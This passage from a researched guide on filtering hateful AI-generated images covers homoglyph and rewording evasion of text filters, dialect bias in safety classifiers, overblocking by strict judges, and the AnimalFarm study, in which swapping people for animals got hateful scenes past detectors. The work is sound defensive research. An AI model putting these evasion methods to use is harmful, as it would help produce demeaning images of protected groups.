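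Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so with five homoglyphs the lowest possible loss is −6. If the average similarity is 0.99 for ordinary prompts and 0.95 for each homoglyph, the loss is −0.99 − (5 × 0.95) = −5.74.

Struppek and colleagues trained the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 500 steps. Each step used 128 ordinary prompts and 128 for each of five homoglyphs, 768 in all. The homoglyphs were the Greek, Cyrillic, Arabic, Korean and African characters from their earlier measurement, and each replaced a Latin o.

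After training, the foreign letters caused almost none of the earlier cultural shift, though a small effect remained in some cases, such as with the African letter. Pictures with and without a homoglyph could still differ slightly, but the differences no longer reflected a culture.

Image quality stayed nearly the same. The researchers measured it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of generated pictures with those of real photographs. A lower score is better, and it rose from 17.05 to 17.22. FID describes the set as a whole, so results for particular prompts could still be worse.

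The bias measurement used the same five characters as the training, so it doesn't show whether the new encoder also treats a Cyrillic а or a Greek capital alpha as a Latin letter. A provider could add more homoglyphs to the training, but would have to test them and check the quality again.

Retraining may also affect people who write in Greek or Russian. The method trains the encoder to treat a Greek omicron as a Latin o when it appears in an English prompt. Omicron also occurs in ordinary Greek words, and the FID score doesn't measure how well the generator still handles those. A provider with Greek-speaking users should compare pictures from Greek prompts before and after retraining.

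### A more robust encoder and multilingual training

Homoglyph unlearning needs a list of characters to unlearn. *Robustness in Both Domains* presents a more general method from 2025, called LEAF, which trains a CLIP encoder to resist many kinds of single-character change. It minimizes

Σᵢ max ‖*E*(*sᵢ*) − *E′*(*sᵢ′*)‖²,

where *sᵢ* is a caption, *sᵢ′* is an altered version of it, and the double bars measure the distance between the two embeddings. As in homoglyph unlearning, *E* is the fixed original encoder and *E′* is the one in training. The "max" means that the method trains on the most damaging change it can find.

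Testing every possible change would take too long, so for each caption, LEAF tries a space at 50 random positions and chooses the position where it moves the embedding furthest. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most damaging one. The method excludes changes that create a new English word, since the encoder should still distinguish "ball" from "bell".

The researchers trained several CLIP encoders on 80,000 captions, and each encoder saw every caption 30 times. In one test, CLIP sorted news articles by topic after an attacker had changed one character. The training raised its accuracy from 44.5% to 63.3%, so it still misclassified more than a third of the articles.

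In an image search test, robust versions of CLIP did worse than the originals on unaltered text. The original version of CLIP ranked the right picture first for 49.1% of ordinary queries and 30.7% of queries with two altered characters. The robust version scored 48.7% and 40.2%. A larger model lost more on ordinary queries, falling from 60.6% to 56.0%. The robust versions in this test also had a retrained image encoder, so the text encoder may not account for the whole loss.

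LEAF is a better choice than homoglyph unlearning if the main problem is that small spelling changes make the picture worse. Homoglyph unlearning is better supported as a way to remove cultural bias, because Struppek and colleagues measured that bias directly. A provider that uses Stable Diffusion XL would have to retrain two text encoders, since that generator combines the output of both.

Struppek and colleagues also propose training encoders on many languages from the start. This would suit people who write in several scripts, because the encoder learns foreign letters as parts of ordinary words instead of ignoring them. The results for the multilingual CLIP and Kandinsky 2.1 suggest that such training may weaken the link between a script and a culture but isn't enough on its own.

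Multilingual training is also the most expensive of the three approaches. A newly trained encoder produces different embeddings from the old one, so the provider has to retrain the image model or at least adapt it. The extra cost is much smaller for a company that is building a new generator anyway.

### Choosing between cleaning and retraining

Most providers should clean the text first. Cleaning works with any generator, including one that the provider can use only through another company's service. The provider can add a newly discovered look-alike, or remove a pair that damages names, by changing one line in a table. After retraining an encoder, by contrast, the provider has to test the whole generator again.

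Cleaning the text also helps the filters, whereas retraining only the generator's encoder doesn't and can make evasion easier. If the encoder reads a Cyrillic а as a Latin one, the generator is more likely to draw a banned object whose name is spelled with the Cyrillic letter, but a keyword list that compares code points still misses the name. LEAF has the same effect with misspelled words, which cleaning can't repair. A provider that installs a more robust encoder therefore needs a filter that can also recognize misspellings.

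Retraining makes more sense than cleaning for a company that publishes its generator for others to download. People who run the generator on their own computers may leave out a separate cleaning program, but the retrained encoder comes with the model. The retrained encoder protects users who receive an altered prompt without knowing it. It won't stop someone who wants the old behavior, because the original encoder still works with the same image model.

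Retraining is also worth considering if many users mix scripts and the table keeps damaging their words, because the encoder can learn to ignore a look-alike in an English sentence without changes to the text. But the published methods are designed for CLIP encoders. A generator built into a language model has no separate CLIP encoder to replace, so its provider would have to develop and test a different form of retraining.

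## Judging what an ordinary-looking prompt asks for

Cleaning a prompt restores altered letters, but it can't show whether the prompt describes a demeaning scene. Suppose a user asks for a cartoon of the red football team's fans as donkeys in a muddy field, with the blue team's fans laughing at them. Every word is spelled normally and none belongs on a keyword list, but the words combine to form an insult. Football fans are not a protected group, but a prompt can demean a protected group in the same way.

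Filters for abusive language often miss such prompts, because an image prompt describes a scene and rarely insults anyone directly. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, cite a 2023 finding that Google's Perspective API flagged as toxic only 1.5% of a public collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, found that plain rewording is still enough to get forbidden pictures, mainly of nudity and violence, from commercial generators.

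A provider therefore needs a filter that evaluates the prompt's meaning. The provider can train a classifier, compare the prompt's embedding with those of known harmful concepts, or use a language model to apply a written policy.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier might recognize the donkey cartoon if its labeled examples included other prompts that ridicule people by drawing them as animals. If most of its hateful examples contained slurs, it probably learned to detect slurs, and it will give the cartoon a low score.

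Scores from different classifiers are also hard to compare. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, had language models turn news captions into harmful prompts and scored the prompts with several text classifiers. For the prompts written by Gemma-2-9B, the average toxicity score was 4% with Detoxify, 34% with a classifier trained on hate speech, and 74% with a general language model that rated how well the label "toxic" fit the text.

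The 74% isn't strong evidence that the general model was the best detector, because the model also gave an average of 46% to the output of Phi-4, which appears to have refused many of the requests. A provider that replaces its classifier has to set a new threshold, based on the scores the new classifier gives to harmless prompts.

### Comparing a prompt with known harmful concepts

An embedding filter blocks the prompt *p* if

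max cos(*e*(*p*), *e*(*c*)) ≥ *τ*,

where *e* gives the embedding, *c* runs through the stored harmful concepts and *τ* is the threshold. The filter can catch a synonym that no keyword list contains.

The decision depends on a single closest match, so a small change in wording can move a prompt across the threshold. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the prompt with sets of examples instead. A small network first adjusts the CLIP embeddings so that harmful and harmless prompts lie further apart. The filter then finds the stored examples of each kind nearest to the prompt, and a second network turns the closeness to each set into a safety score between 0 and 1.

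The invented figures below show the advantage, with a threshold of 0.70 for the single closest match.

| Prompt | Similarity to the closest harmful concept | Average similarity to the nearest harmful prompts | Average similarity to the nearest harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reworded harmful request | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| A request for a history lesson | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The single comparison allows the harmful request and blocks the history lesson. The comparison with both sets favors the correct decision in each case, but only because the harmless set includes other history lessons. A provider that fills the harmless set with landscapes and cats would not get this benefit.

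Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested their system on sexual content, and hate may be harder for it. A nude figure remains much the same subject however the prompt is worded, but a racist picture and a poster against racism share a subject and differ in their attitude to it. An embedding may also fail to record who does what to whom. For example, "red fans laughing at blue fans" and "blue fans laughing at red fans" contain the same words but have different targets.

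### A language model as judge

A language model can classify the donkey cartoon as ridicule and still allow a children's story about donkeys who play football. It can return a yes or no, a reason, or a number. In *Unveiling the Attribute Misbinding Threat in Identity-Preserving Models* (2025), for example, a language model rates each prompt's safety from 0 to 100, counting discrimination as one of the risks, and the filter blocks any prompt that scores below 60.

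Such a judge can have a very low false-positive rate on everyday requests. *AtelierEval* (2026), a test of how well people and language models write image prompts, used GPT-5.2 to check 7,200 prompts for hate and other unsafe content. It flagged two, and a manual check found both harmless, which gives a false-positive rate of about 0.03%. A judge that flagged nothing would have had a rate of zero, and the test contained no set of hateful prompts, so the result doesn't measure the judge's recall.

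A language model can explain its decision, which helps a reviewer, but it costs more to run than a small classifier. It also judges only the text it receives. If a user spreads a hateful meaning over several prompts, each may look harmless by itself.

Reading the prompt alone doesn't show what the generator will draw. In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out that safe-looking prompts can still produce harmful pictures, and that systems that rewrite prompts for safety sometimes change ones that were already safe. In their method, a vision-language model checks the picture and either accepts it or revises the prompt so that the generator can try again.

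They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 prompts about harassment, the category closest to hate. Automated detectors flagged 35% of the pictures when a language model rewrote the prompts without seeing any picture, and 27% after up to three rounds with the vision-language model. With so few prompts, chance could explain part of the difference.

### The same request in five dialects

A filter that judges meaning should treat two prompts alike if they ask for the same picture. Kim and colleagues tested whether this holds for speakers of African American, Chicano, Colloquial Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English. Chicano English developed in Mexican American communities under the influence of Spanish.

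The researchers started with 4,616 prompts in standard American English. They took 2,216 risky ones from T2I-RiskyPrompt and wrote 2,400 harmless ones by expanding photo captions with GPT-5.4. The same model then rewrote each prompt in the five dialects, producing 23,080 dialect prompts, each paired with its original.

Rewriting the prompts in dialect could have changed their meaning and distorted the results, so a different language model translated them back into standard English. OpenAI's moderation service gave the same verdict on the original and the back-translation in 98.9% of pairs, so the meaning seems to have survived. But no native speakers checked the dialect prompts, and some may contain phrases that real speakers wouldn't use.

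The audit covered three filters: NSFW-T, an open-source trained classifier; LatentGuard, which compares embeddings; and OpenAI Moderation, a service that scores text for several kinds of harm. None of them applies a policy that the provider writes, so the results don't show how a language model with such a policy would perform. The dialect rates in the table come from adding the reported changes to the rates for standard American English. "FPR" stands for false-positive rate.

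| Variety of English | NSFW-T recall | NSFW-T FPR | LatentGuard recall | LatentGuard FPR | OpenAI Moderation recall | OpenAI Moderation FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.62% | 15.58% | 37.27% | 3.79% | 30.01% | 0.21% |
| African American | 88.09% | 32.37% | 52.39% | 8.08% | 26.90% | 0.09% |
| Chicano | 76.13% | 43.75% | 45.17% | 2.83% | 28.16% | 0.21% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 74.06% | 21.29% | 41.92% | 8.62% | 28.52% | 0.25% |
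| Indian | 69.41% | 15.70% | 34.56% | 1.29% | 29.78% | 0.17% |
| Jamaican | 73.24% | 8.04% | 41.69% | 6.46% | 25.41% | 0.17% |

NSFW-T wrongly flagged 374 of the 2,400 harmless prompts in standard English and 1,050 in Chicano English. OpenAI Moderation, by contrast, almost never flagged a harmless prompt in any variety, but it missed more of the risky ones in dialect, especially in Jamaican and African American English. Its recall also fell from 31.86% in standard German to 24.14% in Bavarian, and from 27.71% in standard Arabic to 25.23% in Egyptian Arabic.

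Kim and colleagues say LatentGuard over-flags risky prompts in dialect. Catching more risky prompts isn't an error in itself, but it shows that the score depends on more than meaning. The clearer problem is that LatentGuard's false-positive rate more than doubled for African American and Singaporean English.

T2I-RiskyPrompt doesn't cover hate, so these figures don't measure detection of hateful prompts. Of the 2,216 risky prompts, 400 ask for cartoon characters or company logos. A service that looks for abuse has little reason to flag those, so its recall for hateful prompts could be much higher than 30%. A provider still has good reason to repeat the audit on its hate filter, because the filter might block harmless prompts from people in the groups it is supposed to protect.

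Without safeguards, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew pictures with nearly the same automated harm scores for dialect and standard prompts, so the difference did not come from the image generator. But a safeguard that works through the text can carry the difference into the pictures. PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety signal to the prompt's embedding, made 20.16% of the pictures from harmless standard prompts clearly less like the request, compared with 49.75% of those from harmless Chicano English prompts. The measure is rough, since a change of style can also make a picture match the request less well.

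### Dialect or unfamiliar text?

The filters might react to any unfamiliar text, in which case dialect would have no special role. To test this, Kim and colleagues added typing errors to the standard prompts. A program adjusted the number of errors until they had moved the CLIP embedding about as far from the original as the dialect version had. The researchers averaged the results over five random sets of errors and calculated

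bias gap = change with dialect − change with typing errors.

Rewriting harmless prompts in Chicano English raised NSFW-T's false-positive rate by 28.17 points, while adding typing errors instead lowered it by 0.12 points. The classifier gave one harmless prompt about a train at a station a score of 0.15, below its threshold of 0.5. The Chicano English version, with "inside lights all glowing and stuff", scored 0.93, while five versions with typing errors scored between 0.05 and 0.16.

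The control is less conclusive for the other filters. Typing errors matched to Jamaican English raised LatentGuard's false-positive rate by 5.15 points, more than the 2.67 points for the dialect itself. With OpenAI Moderation, errors accounted for 2.79 of the 4.60 points of recall lost in Jamaican English. Unfamiliarity therefore explains some of these two filters' behavior.

NSFW-T treated Indian English much like standard English. This result tells us little about the risky prompts, because their embeddings barely changed in Indian English. It is more informative for the harmless prompts, because Indian and Singaporean English moved their embeddings about equally far, but only Singaporean English clearly raised the false-positive rate.

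Even for NSFW-T, the control doesn't separate dialect from informality. Speakers of many varieties of English say "and stuff", while the standard version of the train prompt was a list of descriptive phrases. A casual version in standard English would have shown how much of the effect comes from tone. The practical problem is the same either way, because a provider has no reason to block someone for writing casually.

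### Repairing the filter with balanced examples

To find the cause, Kim and colleagues trained classifiers of the same type as NSFW-T on different mixtures of their prompts, keeping the total number of training prompts the same. The table shows averages over ten runs of ordinary training. A "group" is one variety of English combined with one label, such as harmless prompts in Jamaican English.

| Share of training prompts in standard American English | Average gap in false-positive rate between the dialects and standard English | Accuracy for the worst group |
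|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.47 points | 68.17% |
| 99.5% | 5.24 points | 84.58% |
| 99% | 0.12 points | 99.54% |
| One sixth, with equal shares for the five dialects | 0.00 points | 99.95% |

The classifier trained only on standard English was 95.04% accurate on average, so anyone who looked only at the average would have missed the problem. About 40 dialect prompts, spread over five dialects, were enough to correct it, leaving the training set 99% standard English.

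If a provider has even fewer examples, it can show them to the classifier more often. When 99.5% of the training data was standard English, drawing equally from every group in each training step reduced the gap from 5.24 to 3.00 points. A more complicated method, which also focuses on the group with the worst results, reduced it to 2.93. The results varied so much from run to run that none of these differences is certain.

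The repair will probably be harder for a real hate filter. The risky and harmless prompts came from different collections and differed in style, so the classifier could have learned to tell the collections apart, which would help explain its nearly perfect accuracy. A provider should train and test on prompts written by people who speak the dialects, including hateful prompts and harmless ones on the same subjects.

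### Strict instructions and overblocking

A provider that uses a language model as judge can make it stricter by changing its instructions. In *PC^2* (2026), a study of political pictures, a strict instruction stopped every attempt to evade the safeguards but also blocked between 22 and 36 of the 36 harmless prompts, depending on the model. An instruction to refuse whenever a sensitive subject appears can make a language model behave like a keyword list, because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

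Whole image services show a similar pattern. Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.898 between safe responses to harmful prompts and refusals of harmless ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Blocking more prompts of both kinds would produce such a correlation, but the correlation doesn't rule out a better judge that improves one measure without worsening the other.

The benchmark also excludes prompts worded to look harmless, so it can't be used to measure how many innocent requests a provider would have to refuse to catch them. Catching these prompts would likely mean refusing more innocent requests than catching any other kind, since they most resemble ordinary prompts.

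Providers already differ in which prompts they refuse. When Urman and colleagues requested pictures on many everyday and political subjects, GPT-Image refused up to 20% of the prompts in the most affected categories, which included policing, immigration and politics, while Google's Imagen refused none. The researchers counted a prompt as refused only after at least five failed attempts, so a user who tried once might have met more refusals.

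A provider can reduce the number of harmless prompts blocked by including permitted cases in the instructions and testing every new version on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects. If a stricter version catches five more hateful prompts in a test but also blocks 200 prompts for history lessons, the provider can discover the problem before releasing it to users.

### Satire, history teaching and counter-speech

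Satire, history teaching and counter-speech (speech that answers hate) can need the same words as a hateful request. A museum may want a panel about Nazi propaganda, and a charity may want a poster against hate crime. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) describes a system whose blocked topics for discrimination and hate include "nazi", "racist" and "hate crime". A filter that blocked every prompt containing these terms would block both requests.

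The case for considering context is that a filter that ignores it blocks people who teach about hate or oppose it. The case against is that a provider usually can't verify a user's purpose. Anyone can write "for a history class" in a prompt, and some of the antisemitic posts that stayed up in CyberWell's study carried a label such as "satire". Pictures also lose their context easily, as when a teacher shows a caricature next to an explanation and a student posts it without one.

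People disagree about individual cases too. Giakoumoglou and colleagues had eight people rate 1,500 AI-generated pictures for five kinds of harm, with at least four ratings per picture. For stereotypes, hate speech and self-harm in particular, the instructions told raters to consider the apparent intent as well as what the picture showed. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

*κ* = (*P* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*),

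where *P* is the observed share of agreement and *Pₑ* is the share expected by chance. If raters agree 90% of the time and chance would produce 75%, kappa is 0.15/0.25, or 0.6.

| Kind of harm | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 0.85 |
| Sexually explicit content | 0.85 |
| Self-harm | 0.80 |
| Stereotypes | 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.61 |

All eight raters had a Greek cultural background, and a more varied group might agree even less about what is hateful. The figures are for pictures, but a provider has to rely on similar human judgments when it labels prompts to train or test a filter, and no filter can match all the labelers if they disagree.

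Cheng and colleagues conclude that there is no universal definition of a harmful or harmless prompt, and show how to generate test prompts that fit a particular policy. Which prompts count as harmful depends heavily on the policy's wording. *SafeVision* (2025), which describes an image filter, cites 2024 policies from Runway, which forbids the "depiction or promotion of animal abuse", and Google, which forbids using its generative AI to "facilitate self-harm". A charity that wanted to expose animal abuse could break Runway's rule just by showing it, but a picture for a campaign to prevent self-harm would probably comply with Google's.

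Readers can use those two rules to compare what each form of rule would mean if a provider applied it to hate. Both rules concern other subjects, though, and don't establish how either company treats satire, teaching or counter-speech about hate today.

| Request | A rule against depicting hate | A rule against promoting hate |
|---|---|---|
| A museum panel that reproduces a propaganda poster | Blocked | Allowed |
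| A cartoon that mocks a racist and shows the racist's symbols | Blocked | Allowed if the target is clear |
| A demeaning joke about a group, with the label "satire" | Blocked | Blocked if the judge looks beyond the label |
| A poster against hate crime without hateful symbols | Allowed | Allowed |

A rule against depicting hateful content is easier to apply consistently than a rule against promoting it, because the judge only has to recognize what the picture would show. A rule against promotion protects more legitimate uses, but the judge has to decide what the intent is, and people agree less about that. A provider that chooses this rule can give the judge more specific questions, such as who is being mocked and whether the picture would still demean a group if someone shared it without its caption.

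## Checking the finished image

Altered letters and careful wording can get a request past a text filter, but they don't hide what the finished picture shows. The cartoon of football fans as donkeys demeans them whether the user described it in slang, in standard English or with a Cyrillic letter in every word. A provider therefore checks the finished picture regardless of how the prompt was worded.

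Checking the finished image costs more than refusing the prompt before generation, because the provider has already paid to generate the picture. The check can also miss a hateful meaning that emerges only across several pictures. Above all, it needs a detector that recognizes hate in a picture, and detectors differ widely in how well they do that.

### How detectors reach a verdict

*Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) introduced Q16, a classifier for offensive or disturbing pictures. Q16 uses CLIP to turn a picture into an embedding and compares that with two stored text embeddings, one for inappropriate pictures and one for all others. The picture gets the label of the closer one.

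The two text embeddings began as short sentences. Training then adjusted their numbers, but not CLIP itself, until they separated photographs that people had rated morally bad from those rated good. In tests on photographs from the same collection, Q16 was right 96.3% of the time. Schramowski and colleagues warn that Q16 may mainly reflect the moral views of the 2,716 people who rated the photographs. It also gives the same verdict for everything objectionable, so the provider can't tell from a flag whether the problem is hate or something else.

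*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned vision-language models to check a picture against a written policy. The policy has nine categories, one of which covers hate, humiliation and harassment, and lists what a picture may and may not show in each. The model returns a rating of safe or unsafe, the category that fits best and a short rationale. Some training examples paired an unsafe picture with a policy that allowed its category and changed the correct rating to safe, which taught the model to follow the policy it is given.

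Helff and colleagues tested the larger LlavaGuard model on their own test pictures, which came from the same dataset as the training pictures, and it had a recall of 91.39%. They say the model would benefit from more synthetic pictures in both the training and test sets.

A general vision-language model can do the same job without special training if its instructions are good enough. Van and Wu (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models*, give the model the meme, a definition of hate and criteria for applying that definition. They ask for a short explanation, a label and a probability from 0 to 1. The criteria cover memes whose picture and caption are harmless separately but hateful together. When asked only whether a meme was hateful, GPT-4o described one hateful example well but classified it as harmless.

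### The AnimalFarm study

Propagandists have long drawn human groups as animals. Nazi propaganda depicted Jews as rats, and a recent AI-generated picture on TikTok that used a gorilla to mock Black women reached 3.9 million views before it was removed. In *AnimalFarm*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) tested how often image generators produce hateful scenes with animals or toys in place of people, and how often detectors recognize them.

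The researchers collected 792 pictures posted on 4chan's politics board in the first half of March 2026. Two annotators independently looked for pictures that demeaned a group through a visible scene and did not depend mainly on text. Both accepted only 35, which targeted Asian, Black, Jewish or Muslim people. The researchers described each scene in words and made five versions, replacing the people with a cat, a rabbit, a fox, a pig or Labubu, a collectible toy with a humanoid body. They wrote each version in English and Chinese, which gave 350 prompts.

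For two other tasks, the team took 30 hateful pictures of people from Wikimedia Commons. In the editing task, the generator had to replace the people with one of the five characters. The conversation task added a second round with a further change to the picture.

Eight generators generated images from the prompts, seven did the editing task and three did the conversation task. The team ran every item three times, for a total of 14,250 planned requests, including second-round requests it skipped because the first round had failed.

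| Task | Planned requests | Pictures produced | Hateful pictures | Hateful share of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image | 8,400 | 7,956 | 7,884 | 99.1% |
| Editing | 3,150 | 2,903 | 2,586 | 89.1% |
| Conversation | 2,700 | 2,265 | 2,114 | 93.3% |
| All | 14,250 | 13,124 | 12,584 | 95.9% |

At least two of five trained annotators labeled each picture independently, and a third settled disagreements. They used a definition of hate published by Anthropic. The first two annotators agreed on 96.0% of the pictures, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.562. Alpha was much lower because almost all the pictures were hateful, so two people assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 91% of the time.

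Before labeling, the annotators saw the version of each scene with people in it. They could call a picture hateful only if it contained recognizable hateful cues itself, but they knew what to look for from the version with people. Someone who came across the cat or the fox on social media might recognize the insult less often, but the study did not test this.

The next table shows how often each generator's planned requests led to a hateful picture. Separate drawing and editing versions from the same company share a row.

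| Generator | Text to image | Editing | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 99.3% | 87.6% | Not tested |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 98.7% | 88.0% | Not tested |
| Seedream 5.0 | 98.7% | 87.3% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.6% | 79.8% | 78.4% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 97.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 97.2% | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| FLUX.2 | 94.0% | 80.0% | Not tested |
| GPT Image 2 | 66.6% | 68.0% | 75.3% |

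GPT Image 2 had the lowest rates because it produced fewer pictures. Every picture it drew from a text prompt was hateful. It produced a picture for 77.3% of the Chinese prompts but only 55.8% of the English ones, although both described the same scenes. The study didn't determine how many of the missing pictures were due to refusals rather than technical failures.

These rates are far higher than those in OpenAI's own tests, where ChatGPT Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 both had a 0.36% failure rate on hate prompts. The two tests used different prompts, and they involved different safeguards because Chu and colleagues reached GPT Image 2 through the API. OpenAI also used automated labels. If its grader had trouble recognizing hate in animal scenes, the test would have counted some hateful images as safe.

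### What the detectors missed

The team then chose 4,370 of the hateful pictures with non-human characters, taking each from only one of the three runs. Before using these pictures, it tested seven detectors on the 30 original pictures of people. Two of the detectors, both commercial moderation services, flagged none, so the team continued with the other five.

| Detector | Recall, 30 originals with people | Text to image | Editing | Conversation | Recall, all 4,370 |
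|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 70.6% | 76.6% | 82.1% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 97% | 62.7% | 72.9% | 78.5% | 67.7% |
| Q16 | 80% | 50.9% | 65.8% | 67.4% | 57.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 36.4% | 48.3% | 56.4% | 42.5% |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 70% | 19.3% | 37.5% | 46.6% | 28.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

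LlavaGuard's 28.0% is far below the 91.39% it scored on its developers' test. That test used mostly photographs and covered many kinds of harm. Chu and colleagues also gave LlavaGuard Anthropic's definition of hate in place of its usual policy, which may have lowered its recall.

A provider that blocked a picture whenever any of the five detectors flagged it would have missed 10.4% of the pictures. It would also have had to pay for five checks and accept the false positives of all five detectors. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* now lists several GPT-6 models, which may do better than GPT-5.5.

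The two zeros probably reflect what the services are built to detect. According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, the service's hate category accepts only text, and a picture sent without text automatically scores 0. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the same restriction. A developer could easily take that 0 to mean the picture is harmless. The response includes a field that lists the types of input each score applies to, and a provider should check it before relying on the score.

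Amazon Rekognition checks pictures for hate symbols, which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists under the labels "Nazi Party", "White Supremacy" and "Extremist". But a scene can demean a group without containing any such symbol.

### Do detectors depend on human faces?

Chu and colleagues suggest that the detectors rely on human features, especially faces, and miss the same stereotypes when they appear on an animal. To examine this in the detector Q16, they chose scenes that it had recognized as hateful with people but not with animals, and mapped which parts of each picture influenced the score. In one pair, the score fell from 0.734 for the person to 0.342 for the cat, and the face had less influence in the cat picture.

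To see which parts of a picture affected LlavaGuard's verdict, researchers divided each picture into an 8 × 8 grid and covered one square at a time with gray. If covering a square lowered the probability of a hateful verdict, it had supported that verdict. Squares around the face supported the verdict in a picture of a person, but most of them had no effect or the opposite effect in the matching cat picture. The probability fell from 0.881 to 0.377.

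These pairs are weak evidence for a general explanation. The researchers chose the Q16 pairs because the detector had failed on the animal version, so the pairs can't show how often faces cause its failures. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the examples don't establish a common cause for all the errors. The maps also cover only Q16 and LlavaGuard, and the other three detectors could fail for different reasons.

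Other results fit the broader idea that non-human characters make detection harder. Four of the five detectors had their highest recall on Labubu, the most humanoid character. All five also did worse on the edited pictures than on the 30 originals they were made from. Chu and colleagues advise against comparing recall across their sets of pictures, and 30 is a small sample, but GPT-5.5's drop from 100% to 76.6% is large enough to take seriously. These results don't isolate the effect of the face, because clothing, posture and the overall impression of a cute animal change too.

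### Putting people back into the scene

One repair, which the study calls depiction reversal, replaces the animals with people in a written description before judging the scene. It needs no training. It would treat the donkey cartoon, with the fans in red and blue scarves, as follows:

1. A vision-language model describes the layout, actions, clothing, objects, background and any text, paying little attention to the species.
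2. A language model rewrites the description with people: a group in red scarves stands in a muddy field while people in blue scarves laugh at them.
3. A language model decides whether the rewritten scene is hateful and explains its decision.

Chu and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash for all three steps, so each picture required three calls to the model. They tested the method on 3,495 hateful and 3,650 harmless pictures. It caught 92.7% of the hateful pictures and wrongly flagged 3 of the harmless ones (0.08%).

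Leaving out step 2 but keeping the same descriptions and judge reduced recall to 69.2%. This is the study's best evidence that non-human characters themselves cause many of the misses, because the two versions differ only in how the text describes the characters. It can't confirm the explanation about faces, since the judge in step 3 never sees a face.

The method missed 255 hateful pictures. In some cases the description omitted a small object or a piece of background text, and in others the rewriting lost the hateful meaning. The donkey example suggests another weakness, since drawing the fans as donkeys is part of the insult and step 2 removes it. Propaganda that draws a group as rats could pass the check for the same reason if nothing else in the scene is demeaning. A provider can reduce this risk by also judging the original picture and sending it to a reviewer if either verdict is "hateful".

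Giving the models more detailed instructions is an alternative that uses fewer resources. When the team listed ways hate can appear and told the models to consider whether the scene would be hateful with people in it, Gemini's recall rose from 66.9% to 81.4%, while GPT-5.5's rose by only about three points.

### A fine-tuned detector

The other main fix is to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to go through the same steps in a single call. Its training set had 698 hateful and 640 harmless pictures. In the first stage, the model learned from worked examples of describing the picture, replacing the characters with people and judging the result. Gemini wrote these examples from the human annotators' labels and explanations.

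The second stage used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. The model wrote eight answers for each picture, and each answer received the reward

*R* = 0.7*c* + 0.1*f* + 0.1*k* + 0.1*g*,

where *c* stands for a correct verdict, *f* for the required format, *k* for covering the items on a checklist and *g* for naming the right target group. A correct verdict alone earned 0.7, while a wrong one could earn at most 0.3, so the model gained little from a well-formatted mistake.

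The comparison below uses the F1 score,

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of hateful pictures caught, *FN* the number missed and *FP* the number of false positives. Chu and colleagues give the false positives only for depiction reversal, but recall and F1 are enough to estimate the others. The fine-tuned detector caught about 3,397 hateful pictures and missed 98, so its F1 of 0.979 implies about 48 false positives, or 1.3% of the harmless pictures.

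| Method | Recall | F1 | False positives among 3,650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with a definition of hate | 76.1% | 0.864 | Fewer than 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash with fuller instructions | 81.4% | 0.897 | Fewer than 10 |
| Description without replacing the animals | 69.2% | 0.795 | About 170 |
| Depiction reversal | 92.7% | 0.962 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned detector, first stage only | 85.3% | 0.904 | About 120 |
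| Fine-tuned detector, both stages | 97.2% | 0.979 | About 48 |

The fine-tuned detector has the higher F1, but about half the pictures in the test set were hateful. In ordinary use almost every picture is harmless, so the detector's false-positive rate, roughly 16 times that of depiction reversal, could matter more than its extra 4.5 points of recall. It is still a practical way to check every picture, because it needs only one call to a small model. A provider could then apply depiction reversal to the pictures the detector flags, although any hateful picture that either method missed would get through.

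### What the narrow set of scenes leaves untested

The 4,370 hateful pictures come from only 65 scenes. Chu and colleagues kept all pictures from the same scene together when they divided the data, so the fine-tuned detector had not trained on any test scene. They also left Labubu out of training, and the detector still caught 96.6% of the hateful Labubu pictures. The detector is therefore unlikely to have simply memorized scenes or characters.

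Even so, the 3,495 hateful test pictures are variations on 52 scenes. If a detector failed completely on one more scene of average size, its recall would fall by about two percentage points. The coverage of groups is also uneven. Judging by the study's query counts, only one of the 30 Wikimedia pictures targeted Muslims, so the editing and conversation results provide very little evidence about hate against them.

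Both annotators had to accept a scene, so the selection favored clear cases. Indirect mockery, which made up most of the antisemitic posts that survived moderation in CyberWell's study, is probably harder to detect. The stereotypes came mainly from English-language online communities, and translating the prompts into Chinese did not add stereotypes from Chinese-speaking ones. The study also left out video and pictures that rely mainly on text.

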